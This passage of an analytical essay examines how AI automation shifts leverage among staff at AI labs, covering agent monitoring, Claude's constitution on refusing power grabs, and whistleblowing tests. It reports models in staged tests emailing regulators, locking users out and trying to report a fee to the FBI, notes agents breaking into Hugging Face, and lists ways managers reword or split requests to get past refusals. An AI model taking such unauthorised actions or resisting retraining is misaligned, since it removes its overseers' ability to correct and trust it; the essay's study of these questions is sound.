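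People also see a smaller part of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. In one respect this is better oversight than human engineers ever had, since nobody recorded everything they did. But management decides what the monitors look for and who reads the results, whereas an engineer who comes across something alarming in a colleague's work can decide for herself that it matters.

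### Fewer people, each harder to replace

Automation could also concentrate leverage in a small group of staff instead of removing it. Somebody still has to choose the goals, protect the models from theft, judge the results and approve the next step. If automation makes the rest of the work fast and cheap, the company depends more on the people who do these jobs.

Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science which holds that the steps nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on coding and experiments and 10 on human decisions and review. If the reviewers take twice as long, the project takes 10 per cent longer. If AI cuts the 90 days to one, the project takes 11 days, and reviewers who take twice as long extend it to 21, nearly double.

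Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. A later study of the company, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents working with an employee spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

Good judgement also remains hard to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had led a session with Claude off course, and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. These results suggest that a company would miss its best researchers, but they rely on an AI judge and cover only single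 steps in a session, so they show little about who should choose a research programme.

The replaceability argument implies that staff lose their leverage if an AI system or a willing colleague can easily take over an objector's task. It also implies that the few staff who remain gain leverage if no other person or system can do their work.

Hiring patterns may make senior staff scarcer. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent since early 2025, and that managers now look more for autonomy and judgement. If other companies do the same, fewer people will get the experience to replace today's senior researchers, though the next generation of models might replace those researchers before a shortage develops.

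People who do essential work can still be easy to replace. If a reviewer refuses to approve a training run, her manager can give the job to someone who approves it without reading the results. The company needs her in particular only if a careless approval would soon cause it trouble, or if she has a formal role that management can't quietly give to someone else. Some security staff may have more leverage because they control access to the models and the computers, though a sensible company never gives one person sole control of that access.

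A small group can coordinate more easily than a large one. Ten people can find out over lunch what the others think, while several hundred need an organiser and a secret list of signatures. But management can choose ten people for their loyalty and pay them enough to make leaving very expensive. A source is also harder to hide in a small group, because if only ten people knew about a plan that reached a newspaper, a security team could question all of them in a day.

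Shifting leverage to a few senior people changes whose objections count, even if total leverage stays the same. A company could become more responsive to them while no longer needing to listen to the junior engineer who noticed that a safety test was a sham. That engineer may have less to gain from the company's success than senior staff do, and may be the only person who ran the test.

### Could an AI system refuse or report?

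If AI systems take over the work of people who might have refused, developers could try to train the systems to refuse. Anthropic has tried to do this through its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company wants its model to behave.

The constitution makes much the same argument as Davidson and his colleagues. People who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether someone is using or gaining power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether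 the person is acting openly. The constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to help with the most extreme attempts to seize control of a society.

Anthropic is much more cautious about reporting. It accepts that an AI system might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to an outside authority after trying everything else. For now, however, it wants Claude to "basically rule out" doing so without permission, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may raise concerns with the people it is working for, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has given it. When Claude refuses, it should aim to avoid taking part and should not use the refusal to bargain for wider influence.

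Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tested the model in invented situations where users were doing something seriously wrong, such as falsifying safety data from a drug trial. Researchers gave the model access to tools like email and told it to act boldly or take the initiative. It frequently did, sometimes sending evidence to regulators and journalists or locking users out of their own systems. Anthropic warned that the model might do the same when its information was incomplete or misleading.

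Other researchers later tested how models from several developers responded to staged misconduct (*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, 2025). The models differed widely in how often they contacted outsiders. They were more likely to do so if their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less likely if they had a more complex task or more obvious alternatives to doing so. Whether a model reports its user may therefore depend on a few lines of instructions that the user's own company wrote. The tests can't establish what models would do about real wrongdoing, partly because a model may recognise that a situation is staged.

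The case for training models to refuse is strongest for the kind of act the constitution singles out. An AI system has no unvested equity, visa or family to support, so the pressures that keep employees quiet don't apply. It can also refuse wherever the company uses it, including on projects that only two or three people know about. If the rule is public, outsiders with access to the model can test whether the model follows it. A refusal also leaves people in charge, since they can do the work themselves, look for another system or reconsider.

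Reporting has the same advantages but carries far more risk. An AI system often sees a few documents without the conversation that explains them, and it can't easily ask a colleague. In one published simulation, a Claude model managed a vending-machine business and decided to close it. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Mistakes this obvious should become rarer, but the number of decisions is enormous. If agents made a billion decisions a month and wrongly accused someone once in every ten million, they would make 100 false accusations a month. Someone could also forge evidence of a crime to trick a model into sending a company's secrets to a stranger.

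A deeper objection is that a system that acts against its operators whenever it is sure they are wrong is safe only if its judgement is good, and nobody can yet establish that reliably. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also acting without authorisation. An engineer who finds that a model has copied files to an outside address needs to be able to treat this as a fault, without first asking whether the model had a good reason. Refusals pose a milder risk to human control. If models did nearly all of a company's work and could refuse to help correct or retrain themselves, people might be unable to fix a model whose values had gone wrong.

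The company can also train the refusals away. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it, and it acknowledges that the document doesn't fully fit some of its specialised models. Developers already keep unrestricted "helpful-only" models for research. A manager may not need such a model to get around a refusal. He can reword the request, divide it into harmless-looking pieces or start a new session in which the model has no memory of having refused. A human employee who refuses will remember what she was asked to do, and she can compare notes with a colleague who received another piece of the task.

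Developers could reduce some of these risks by giving models a limited way to report concerns, such as a confidential message to a board committee or an agreed outside evaluator. Staff there would check the evidence before acting. The recipient would have to be independent of the company's executives, or the reports would go to the people they were about. Whistleblower laws would not protect the model from being retrained after it made a report, so the recipient would also need to know if anyone had changed how often the model reported.

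Removing a model's refusals still requires staff to prepare the training, run it and give colleagues access to the altered model. Any of these employees can object or tell a regulator. If the company has promised in its published safety framework to keep those refusals, an employee in California who reports the breach may have legal protection. That protection would be of little use if one executive could have another AI system make the change, because there might be no other employee who knew about it.
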